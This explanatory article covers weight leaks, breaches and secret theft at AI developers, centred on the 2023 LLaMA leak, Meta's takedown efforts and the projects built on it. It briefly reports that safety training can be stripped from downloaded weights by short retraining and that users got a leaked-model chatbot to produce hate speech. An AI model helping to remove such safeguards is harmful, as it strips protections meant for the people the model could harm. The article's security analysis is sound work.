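# Weight leaks, breaches and secret theft at AI developers, and how they were disclosed

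## What can be taken from an AI developer, and who finds out

Much of the value of companies that build large AI models is in information: the trained models, the methods for making them, and the designs of the chips and data centres that run them. Since 2023, intruders, employees and people with legitimate copies have taken or passed on information of each kind. The best-documented cases concern the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA (2023); an early model from the French company Mistral (2024); a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal staff forum, which became public in 2024; and Google's AI chip secrets, over which US prosecutors brought charges in 2024. The cases differ in what a holder could do with the material, and at least as much in who learned of the loss and how soon.

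### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Running the model means doing arithmetic on those numbers, so anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run and alter the model without its developer. In a 2024 study, RAND, a US research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

The main reason to steal a model's weights is to avoid the cost of developing the model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, makes the strongest claim about the consequences of theft. It says that for many providers the model is the entire product, and that a competitor with the file could offer it at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the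 original provider's advantage. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since the competitor still has to pay for the machines that run the model. The RAND study, as quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says more carefully that in some cases, though not all, the weights allow use of the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests by changing their weights. Many limits on content and use are therefore in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and someone with the file could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. One way to do this is to briefly train the model on examples of the behaviour its developer suppressed. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can also monitor what users ask, block some users and patch the model, but it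 can't do this for a copy on someone else's machine.

How hard a model is to move depends on the size of its file, and a simple rule gives the size:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

An invented model with 40 billion parameters, which here means individual weights, takes up 80 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes). That fits on a cheap portable drive. Quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, shrinks the file. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the same model takes up 20 gigabytes but loses some quality, because each weight is stored less precisely. Developers quantise models to make them cheaper and faster to run, but it also shortens the download for someone copying a model. At 100 megabits per second, the download takes 27 minutes instead of an hour and three quarters.

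The size of the file can also help defenders. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, so that the weights stay in even if other security measures fail. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobits per second, the 80-gigabyte file above would take 74 days to send out. The limit also restricts legitimate transfers. Anything over it has to travel on encrypted physical media, and according to the draft, training a model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

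Once a copy of a file has left the developer, nobody can recall it, because every copy is as good as the original and any holder can make more. Code and model hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files they host, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated person can still find a copy that somebody rehosted or kept on a disk. After a theft that never becomes public, there may be only one outside copy, but the developer cannot verify that.

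### Know-how and hardware designs

Know-how is much harder for a developer to keep in one place than weights, which can be held on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a model architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a whole training recipe. These insights exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and people's heads, often in several at once. Some fit in a few sentences, and participants in the study's workshop said that even a transformative idea could get out through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limits on bandwidth don't prevent leaks of this kind.

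The holder of a stolen recipe still needs computing power, data and engineers who can follow it, whereas the holder of a weight file has a finished model to run. But a recipe stays useful for longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

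The same study found that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. At that rate, a secret worth one year of progress would save a thief about two thirds of the computing power otherwise needed. This assumes that the thief can train such a model at all and that nobody else discovers the method in the meantime. Some methods keep their value for years, others only for weeks.

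Whether losing the weights or the notes is worse depends a good deal on who gets them. A criminal group would probably get more out of the weights, while a rival laboratory with its own data centres might well prefer the notes. A thief who can't use the notes may be able to sell them to someone who can.

Designs for chips and data centres fit neither description, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave computing hardware out of their definition. But their point about complementary resources seems to apply more strongly here. A chip design consists of drawings, specifications and code, and using it takes engineers who understand it, a factory able and willing to make the chip, and software to run on the chip. Having the documents saves time, including the time their owner spent on ideas that failed. As with a weight file, nobody can take back a copied document. But its holder has to do a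 lot more work before it is of much use, so a company or a court that learns of the theft early may still be able to do something about it.

### Leaks, breaches and theft by insiders

In a leak, someone with authorized access passes the material on. In a breach, someone gets into a system without authorization. Theft by an insider starts out like a leak, since the employee may be allowed to open the files, but then takes them for personal gain or to benefit another company or a government. The law may treat such material as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret.

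The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight theft as of December 2025. This much-quoted line holds only for theft in the narrower sense, which excludes leaks. By then the leaked LLaMA files had been in circulation for more than two years and the leaked Mistral file for nearly two. The line also needs qualifying because of a later incident. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, listed model weights among the compromised data in a statement of 9 November 2026. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* gives the company's wording as "incomplete models", so the intruders may have taken less than a working system.

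Access to a model also differs from possession of it. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a private access key in a code repository on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key opened at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them apparently trained on data from Musk's other companies. Anyone who found the key could put questions to these models. That exposure is serious, but the company can end it by cancelling the key, and it has no such way to disable a copied file. Thiergart and colleagues still include a model's outputs among a laboratory's critical assets, because an outsider can use them to train an imitation.

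The usual scale for how well developers guard their weights comes from the 2024 study. The study identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice are mainly state institutions. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

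*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 and says some have begun on level 4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, reports limits on outgoing bandwidth, though it enforces them in the network and not in the hardware, as level 4 would require. This assessment is one person's judgement and not an audit, but an outsider would struggle to do much better because people outside the companies lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about security (Brundage et al., 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less specific but broadly agrees, saying that security varies across the industry and may not hold against sophisticated attackers. The group behind the level 5 draft hopes to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029, which implies that no company has reached it yet.

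### Who hears about it, and when

The same questions apply to every incident of this kind:

1. When did the company know? The date of the theft matters less here than the date on which someone at the company noticed it.
2. Whom did it tell? Staff, the board, the police, affected customers or partners, and the public are separate audiences, and a company can inform any one of them and leave out the rest (the law now compels some of these reports).
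3. How much detail did it give? "An incident occurred" and a list of the files that left the building are both disclosures.
4. What happened next? This covers what others did with the material, and also what happened to the company, to the person responsible and to anyone who raised the alarm.

A disclosure is voluntary if the company makes the incident public before anyone else does, and forced if the company comments only after a leaker, journalist, victim or court has made it public. Disclosure delay is the time between when the company discovers an incident and when the public learns of it. The delay is a poor guide to whether a disclosure is voluntary, because a company may volunteer the news after a year or have to respond within hours to a file that has already spread widely online.

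A quick voluntary disclosure is usually incomplete. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, announced an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. The company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it could not yet say whether this included partner or customer data. First statements can also be wrong. Fireworks AI at first reported no evidence of access to its customers' models or datasets but later, according to TechRadar, updated its statement to include both. The amount of detail in a disclosure is therefore meaningful only together with its date.

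The delay is harder to measure than the definition suggests, as the xAI key shows. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed credentials, alerted the xAI employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when a security consultant's public post caught GitGuardian's attention and the firm wrote to xAI's security team. The repository was gone within hours. The delay was about two months if xAI "knew" when its employee received the alert, but there was none if it knew only when its security team did, because the consultant had already posted about the key publicly. This was also not a forced disclosure in the strict sense, because xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment and the public learned of the incident without any statement from the company.

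The main limit of the evidence is that it leaves out incidents that companies have kept secret. Suppose ten companies are known to have hidden a theft. Silence must have failed in all ten cases, or nobody would know about them. There would be ten known failures if only ten companies had ever tried silence and it never worked, but also if a thousand had tried it and it worked 99% of the time. Nobody can therefore tell from the known cases how often silence works.

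Incidents that the company never noticed are also missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The cases that become public are also unlikely to be representative of the rest. A leaker who posts a model on a file-sharing network makes the incident public by doing so. An intelligence service that wants to use a stolen model or training recipe has good reason to keep the theft secret, and if the victim also keeps quiet, it may never become public.

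## The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and Meta's attempt to remove the files

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said that few researchers had full access to large language models, which made it hard for them to find out how the models work and to reduce problems such as bias and false statements. Meta therefore offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence. It would consider requests case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories.

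Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, approved applicants got an email with a signed link, pasted the link into a short script and ran the script to download the files. A signed link is a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission.

In the announcement, Meta also said it was "publicly releasing" the model, although people had to apply for access. Some of those who later spread the files argued that Meta could hardly object, since it advertised LLaMA as open source. The announcement mentions open science but never open source, though its wording could easily have given that impression.

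### From 4chan to Hugging Face

About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another instead of from a central server, so the file stays available as long as somebody keeps sharing it.

Reports differ on which day the model leaked. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the leak to Friday, 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at around 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, in a long-running thread about role-playing with chatbots. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was Thursday morning in the United States at that point. Friday is the usual date, but the Thursday one is more precise,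 and people outside 4chan could easily have taken a day to notice the post.

Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA repository on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there by opening a "pull request", which other visitors can read whether or not the owner accepts it. This one, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", put the torrent link next to the link to Meta's application form, so people who came to the repository to learn how to apply could also find a way to get the weights without applying. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternate set of weights, according to Analytics India Magazine.

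Over the weekend of 4 and 5 March, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known on GitHub as shawwn, published a faster way to download the weights in a repository called llama-dl. He described how he found it in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript. He had started the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's personal download link, which still worked. It delivered the weights from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes per second, so Presser had them within about half an hour.

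About two hours later, the link stopped working. Presser believed Meta had disabled it, and the timing suggests he was right, though signed links can also expire on their own. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The service doesn't charge for outgoing data, which keeps the bill down when thousands of people download a file this large. Presser pointed his script at the new copy, and his post about it had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, but he had no count.

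Other users put copies on Hugging Face. *Runaway LLaMA*, a contemporary news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened promptly.

### Checking the leak by its size

The rule from the previous section (parameters times bytes per parameter) makes it possible to check whether the torrent held what people said it held. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the four models come to 236 gigabytes:

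| Model | Size at 16 bits per weight | Size at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| All four | 236 GB | 59 GB |

In the description of his script, shawwn gives the exact total as 235,164,838,073 bytes, or 235.2 gigabytes. (He also writes "219G", which is the same amount counted in units of 1,024³ bytes.) The estimate is off by less than half a percent, which rounding in the parameter counts would explain. Meta's figure of 33 billion parameters for the third model fits this total better than the 30 billion that both Presser and The Verge list, which would bring the set to 230 gigabytes, about 5 too few.

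According to Analytics India Magazine, the original post contained only the smallest and largest models, which together would take up 144 gigabytes. If that is right, somebody added the other two very quickly, because the torrent Presser tested held all four.

Two checks gave stronger evidence than file size that the leaked files were genuine. Presser downloaded the weights from Meta's servers and then opened the torrent with those files already in place. A torrent program compares each piece of a file with a fingerprint stored in the torrent before sharing it, and Presser's program began sharing at once. The torrent on 4chan therefore contained the same files that Meta was sending out. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante also told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched.

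### Why the access rules failed

Meta could control access only before the download, by refusing an applicant or withdrawing a link. Once the download finished, the recipient had a complete copy, and only the licence prohibited sharing it. A licence gives the owner grounds to sue someone who breaks it, but it can't stop them from copying the file.

Handing out many such copies makes a leak likely even if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that each of $n$ recipients leaks the file with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

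$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With an invented $p$ of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000, and a single leak is enough to make the files public. The true value of $n$ is hard to find. In a joint letter in June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still asking Meta how many researchers it had approved (Hawley, 2023). The formula also leaves out honest but careless recipients, who might, for instance, keep the files on a shared university server.

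The signed link was not tied to the person who received it, so it also worked for Presser. The same link gave access to all four model sizes. Meta could have sent the small models to many people and the 65-billion-parameter model to a few, which would have reduced $n$ for the most important file.

Meta could have controlled access more strictly by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting researchers send questions to the models, as OpenAI did. This would very probably have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped researchers from looking inside the models or freely retraining them, both of which Meta wanted to allow. There was no established way to do so at scale without giving out the weights.

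After the leak, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, was more worried about future releases. She told The Verge that if people don't respect a company's good-faith attempt to share with researchers, other companies will find it harder to share anything.

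### What is known about the leaker

The person who posted the torrent used the name "llamanon". None of the contemporary accounts gives a real name, and Meta does not appear to have announced one since.

Some people speculated at the time that the leaker worked at Meta. Presser thought the source was someone Meta had approved and sent a link, and the link inside the torrent is decent evidence for this. Because that person had authorized access, the incident is a leak and not a breach by the definitions used here. The link doesn't quite prove that the approved person was the poster, because anyone who obtained it could have used it, as Presser did.

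Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked model contained a unique identifier that Meta had put there to catch leakers, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. The report may well be a garbled version of the story about the link, which was unique to one recipient but was in a file next to the weights, not in the weights themselves. Di Ferrante's comparison is also some evidence against a hidden mark, since two copies with different marks would not match exactly, though The Verge does not explain how he compared them. Presser expected that Meta could look up the link in its own records, which was a reasonable guess about how the approval system worked. If Meta looked, it did not publish the result.

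### What Meta said in public

Meta gave its fullest statement to Vice, which published it in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Boughedda, writing for Investing.com, dates the article to a Tuesday, which must be 7 March. A spokesperson wrote that Meta aimed to share advanced models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them, and that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. The spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

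The statement neither confirmed nor denied the leak. The word "tried" understated what had happened, since a complete copy had been circulating for at least four days. "Circumvent" also doesn't fit very well if Presser's account is right that the leaker got access through the approval process and then broke the terms.

Meta also refused to discuss with The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, repeated the statement about circumvention. Fortune (2023) reports that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

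This was a forced disclosure, and the delay is almost meaningless here. If Meta cut off the leaker's link itself, it knew of the leak by about 5 March, but by then anyone reading 4chan had known for a day or more. Meta could still have added details, such as how many people had received the weights or whether it had found the source, but it gave none.

Meta's removal requests were stronger evidence that the leaked files were genuine than its press statements were. By the time Vice published its article, Meta had already demanded that a hosting site take down a user's copy, calling it an unauthorized distribution of Meta's property. Meta would have had little reason to make that claim if the files were fake.

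### The removal requests

That first known request became public when Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a staff message about it and warned users not to upload LLaMA weights. Vice describes the message as coming from GitHub, but the copy was more likely on Hugging Face, since Delangue shared the message and it refers to a "published model". The repository was offline when Vice wrote about it.

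The best-known request came about two weeks later, on 20 March, when a firm called OpSec Online sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on Meta's behalf. It was a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners get material taken off a website quickly without going to court. A site that promptly removes the material identified in a valid notice is generally not liable for what its user posted.

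The notice identified LLaMA as Meta's property and listed one address, Presser's llama-dl repository. The repository didn't contain the weights, only Presser's description and a script of a few lines that downloaded them from Cloudflare. Meta's agent accounted for this by accusing GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating" the download. The text also mentions streaming and exhibiting, so it was probably adapted from a template for films. The DMCA covers links to infringing material, so Meta had some basis for a notice against a script, but the notice could at most remove a way to find the files, which would remain on Cloudflare.

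GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the original and 402 forks. A fork is a user's personal copy of someone else's repository, and GitHub tracks which forks descend from which original. Meta's agent stated that, based on a representative sample, all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original did. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub acted on that statement and processed them all together. The repositories held a script, so the figure does not count copies of LLaMA, of which there could have been far more or, conceivably, fewer.

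GitHub publishes the notices it receives and explains that doing so implies no judgement about their merit. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a report by Business Insider, says that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub then restored it, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal action. Under the DMCA, a site that receives a valid counter-notice restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court in the meantime. The restoration therefore shows only that Meta did not sue, not whether the user was right.

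### Does copyright cover weights?

Meta had a practical reason to rely on copyright, which binds everyone and has a standard takedown procedure. Its licence bound only the people who had accepted it, so Meta could use it against the leaker but not against strangers who got the weights through a torrent. Trade secret law can reach some strangers, but it has no takedown procedure, and Meta would have had to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, even though it had sent complete copies to an unknown number of outsiders.

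It is hard to claim copyright in LLaMA's weights because US copyright protects original expression by a human author, and nobody wrote the weights. A training program repeatedly adjusted billions of numbers until the model became good at predicting the next word, and no person chose the individual numbers. Copyright also doesn't protect a method or system as such, and the cost of training isn't grounds for protection. An opponent of protection can add that the weights are more like a machine part than a text, since people value them for what they do.

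However, people at Meta selected and mixed the training data, designed the model's architecture and decided how to train it. Copyright can protect a creative selection of facts, though not the facts themselves. It also protects a computer program after a compiler has translated it into machine code that no human wrote directly. A court could similarly regard the weights as the product of human choices.

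The comparison with machine code is limited because a compiled program still carries the programmer's own expression, step by step, whereas it's hard to point to anything in a weight file that expresses a decision by Meta's engineers. The case against copyright protection therefore seems somewhat stronger, at least in the United States, but Meta's dispute with Presser ended without a court deciding the question.

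People often confuse the question of whether Meta held copyright in the weights with whether a model infringes the copyright in the works it was trained on. Authors who sued Meta argued that LLaMA was itself an adaptation of their books. In November 2023 the judge called this idea "nonsensical", as quoted in Willison (2023), but the ruling did not decide whether Meta had any rights in the weights. Commentators cited by Plagiarism Today pointed out that Meta was in an awkward position, because it had trained on copyrighted works without permission and then used copyright to protect the result.

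### Whether the files went away

Meta's notice to GitHub targeted one script and could not remove the copies of the weights that people were already sharing. By the time Meta's agent sent it, the torrent had been circulating for 17 days, and people had begun to repackage it. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) records a torrent of converted weights on 9 March and a new version of a 4-bit torrent on 11 March. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) notes that by 13 March people had the smallest model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) and on a phone.

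The weights remained easy to find afterwards. The Hugging Face page for Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF* offers a converted version of the smallest model and links to a torrent of all four, labelled 4 April 2023, two weeks after the GitHub notice and about four weeks after Delangue's warning. The page for pyllama, a package in the main public directory for Python, also directs users to a torrent for the weights. A full copy of shawwn's *llama-dl* script remained on an independent code server, which a notice addressed to GitHub did not cover.

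A takedown notice works only if its recipient can delete the file and has something to lose by refusing. Hugging Face and GitHub meet both conditions, but a torrent has no such recipient, because the people sharing it are scattered, mostly anonymous and easily replaced. Meta could have tried to pursue them one at a time, as record companies once did with people who shared music, but there is no sign that it did. Presser had predicted that it wouldn't, reasoning that going after people who only wanted to try the model would damage Meta's reputation among researchers.

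The notices may still have had some effect on people who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a Stanford University team, which had built a chatbot on LLaMA, held back its weights while it discussed the matter with the company. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, a thin source, reports that Meta wrote in 2026 to an open-source project named Heretic about its derivatives of later Llama models, and that the project removed them from every repository it controlled. Legal pressure of this kind works on identifiable people with reputations to protect, who are mostly not the people Meta had in mind when it restricted access to prevent misuse.

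Nobody knows how many more downloads there would have been without the notices. They probably deterred some casual users, and they put on record that Meta had not consented to the distribution, which might have mattered if a competitor had built a product on the leaked files. Any attempt to get the weights back under Meta's control was already hopeless on the first weekend, when Presser took only 90 minutes to replace the one source that Meta could switch off. Mistral did not ask for removal when it had a leak of its own the following January.

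## What followed from the public LLaMA leak

Within about a week of the leak, programmers and university researchers began to publish work built on LLaMA. Some of the best-known projects may have used copies of the weights that Meta had given to approved applicants, though accounts from the time often credit all of the work to the leak.

### llama.cpp

In March 2023, language models like LLaMA normally ran in data centres. Willison estimated that running GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take several graphics processors costing more than $8,000 each. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on the ordinary processor of an Apple laptop. Willison recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026) that Gerganov wrote that he had hacked it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked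 correctly.

Under the instructions published with llama.cpp (2023), users had to obtain Meta's original weights, convert them to a 16-bit file, quantise that file to 4 bits per weight and start the program. The quantised 7-billion-parameter model took up about 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion one just under 8. Both were slightly larger than half a byte per parameter because the files also stored a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Willison ran the smaller model on his laptop on the night of the release and the larger one the next morning. Meta had claimed that the larger model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. It had tested the model at full precision, so the laptop version was probably a little worse.

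Other people quickly made the model run faster on phones. On 13 March, a phone took 26 seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A day later, an older phone took one second, according to Willison in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta had trained LLaMA to continue a text, so it was poor at following instructions. On 13 March a Stanford University team announced *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which fixed this by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions with answers. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had generated them, starting from 175 instructions that people had written. Generating the text cost less than $500, and the training, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips, cost less than $100.

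The five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The usual 95% interval for a win rate, if the comparisons are independent, is

$$\frac{90}{179} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} \approx 50\% \pm 7\%$$

The result is therefore consistent with a true win rate of about 43% to 58%. That range accounts for chance, but not for the judges having built Alpaca or for Alpaca having learned its style from the model it was compared with. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca often made things up. In one of their examples, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

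Vicuna followed on 30 March. A team from several universities trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, for around $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claims that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a widely repeated figure. The team had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 80 questions and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

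But Vicuna scored 704 on the same questions when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca. GPT-4's scores evidently depended on the competing answer, so it's hard to interpret them as percentages. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

Both prices leave out the cost of training LLaMA itself. LMSYS puts the training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 135,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Training Vicuna from it took eight chips for one day, or 192 GPU-hours, 0.14% as much. Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, 0.03% of the 82,000 used to train its base model. Neither team could have made a comparable chatbot for a few hundred dollars without the weights that Meta had already paid to train.

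### Which projects needed the leak

| Project | Reported cost | How its makers got LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | One evening of work | Unknown; the program comes without weights |
| Alpaca | Under $600 | Not stated, probably from Meta |
| Vicuna | About $300 | Not stated, quite possibly from Meta |
| BasedGPT | Not reported | From a legitimate download, according to its maker |

Both university teams were the kind of applicant Meta had in mind. The Stanford team also thanked Meta and asked it for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, which it would be unlikely to do if it had used the LLaMA files from 4chan. This is decent evidence that Stanford got LLaMA from Meta. The evidence is weaker for the Vicuna team, which published its weights straight away under LLaMA's noncommercial terms.

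Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, put the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chat service Discord as BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, one of the first notorious uses of LLaMA didn't depend on the leak. The Decoder cites Reddit users who said Meta granted access without much questioning, which would fit his account, but anonymous comments are poor evidence.

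*The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* presents llama.cpp as a result of the leak, but its only evidence is that the program appeared shortly afterward. Gerganov could have got his copy of the model from the leak or from Meta. The leak probably mattered more for the people who used his program. Without it, a hobbyist with a laptop and no research record would have had no model to run.

Nobody has measured how much research the leak added. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), an economics paper, comes closest. It followed about 6,400 GitHub users who had contributed code to papers on language models and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to software unrelated to AI. After LLaMA came out, the first group's activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the second's, depending on the method and the period.

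Habibi admits that this is weak evidence of cause, because the field was already growing quickly and GPT-4 appeared on 14 March. In a shorter comparison that ends before GPT-4, the increase is smaller but still clear. The study also counts from Meta's announcement on 24 February. Activity fell in the first week and rose in later ones, when the torrent was circulating. Approved applicants were presumably also starting to use their copies then, and Habibi has no data on who used LLaMA or where they got it, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the torrent.

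In safety research, *Position* (2025), which calls for developers to release small versions of their leading models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives. Such studies are a benefit of access to weights. But the count covers the whole LLaMA family, including later versions that anyone could download with Meta's permission, so it is weak evidence of the leak's effect.

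### Predicted and observed misuse

When the files came out, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," The Verge reported. Willison also expected romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation. According to CyberScoop, spam and disinformation were possible straight away, but more specialised harmful uses would take a fair amount of skill in retraining the model.

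Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody knew everything these models could do. Each widely distributed model, he wrote, therefore gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

The cases on record by June 2023 were much milder than a phishing campaign. In a letter criticizing Meta, two US senators cited people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations on the app. They also cited the Alpaca demo, which Stanford had taken offline. BasedGPT was another case. The senators would have had every reason to mention a phishing campaign if they had known of one. But only three months had passed since the leak, and victims rarely know what software a scammer used.

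Later evidence mostly concerns what people could do with such models. In an experiment, Ladish and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released on purpose, for less than $200. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama 1 and Llama 2 both include a model of that size, and even if the researchers used Llama 1, they could have got it from any of several sources.

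Phishing is even harder to attribute, because the text of an email doesn't reveal which model wrote it. The Stanford team added a watermark to its demo, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. Someone running a private copy can leave it out. To blame a scam on the leak, an investigator would have to find the scammer's model, trace the file to the torrent, and show that the scammer wouldn't have used ChatGPT or another open model instead.

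It is therefore impossible to say how much spam or fraud the leak caused. The predictions were right that such misuse was possible, and the lack of attributed cases isn't evidence against the leak having caused "loads" of it.

### The senators' letter

In a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, gave Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nine days to answer nine questions. They asked what risk assessment Meta had made before handing out LLaMA, how it had vetted the recipients, and what it had done since to track misuse, and they requested copies of any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through its own servers, and whether it had any rule for deciding when to keep a model private. Two questions were about Meta's use of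 its customers' data to train AI.

The letter is more balanced than its critics suggested. It acknowledges that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Its main complaint is that Meta should have foreseen the leak, which seems fair given how Meta distributed the weights.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The senators write that Stanford took Alpaca down because it gave false and troubling answers, while Taori and colleagues cite hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The senators also point out that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. The difference in safeguards is real, but the senators were comparing a finished product with a raw model that Meta had never trained to refuse requests.

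Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. It is unclear whether Meta ever answered the questions in writing. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a threat to open-source software. Later that month, VentureBeat published *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*.

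### Llama 2 and the White House commitments

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Three days later, Meta and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This commitment was consistent with the release of Llama 2, because it applied to weights that a company wanted to keep private and left each company free to publish others.

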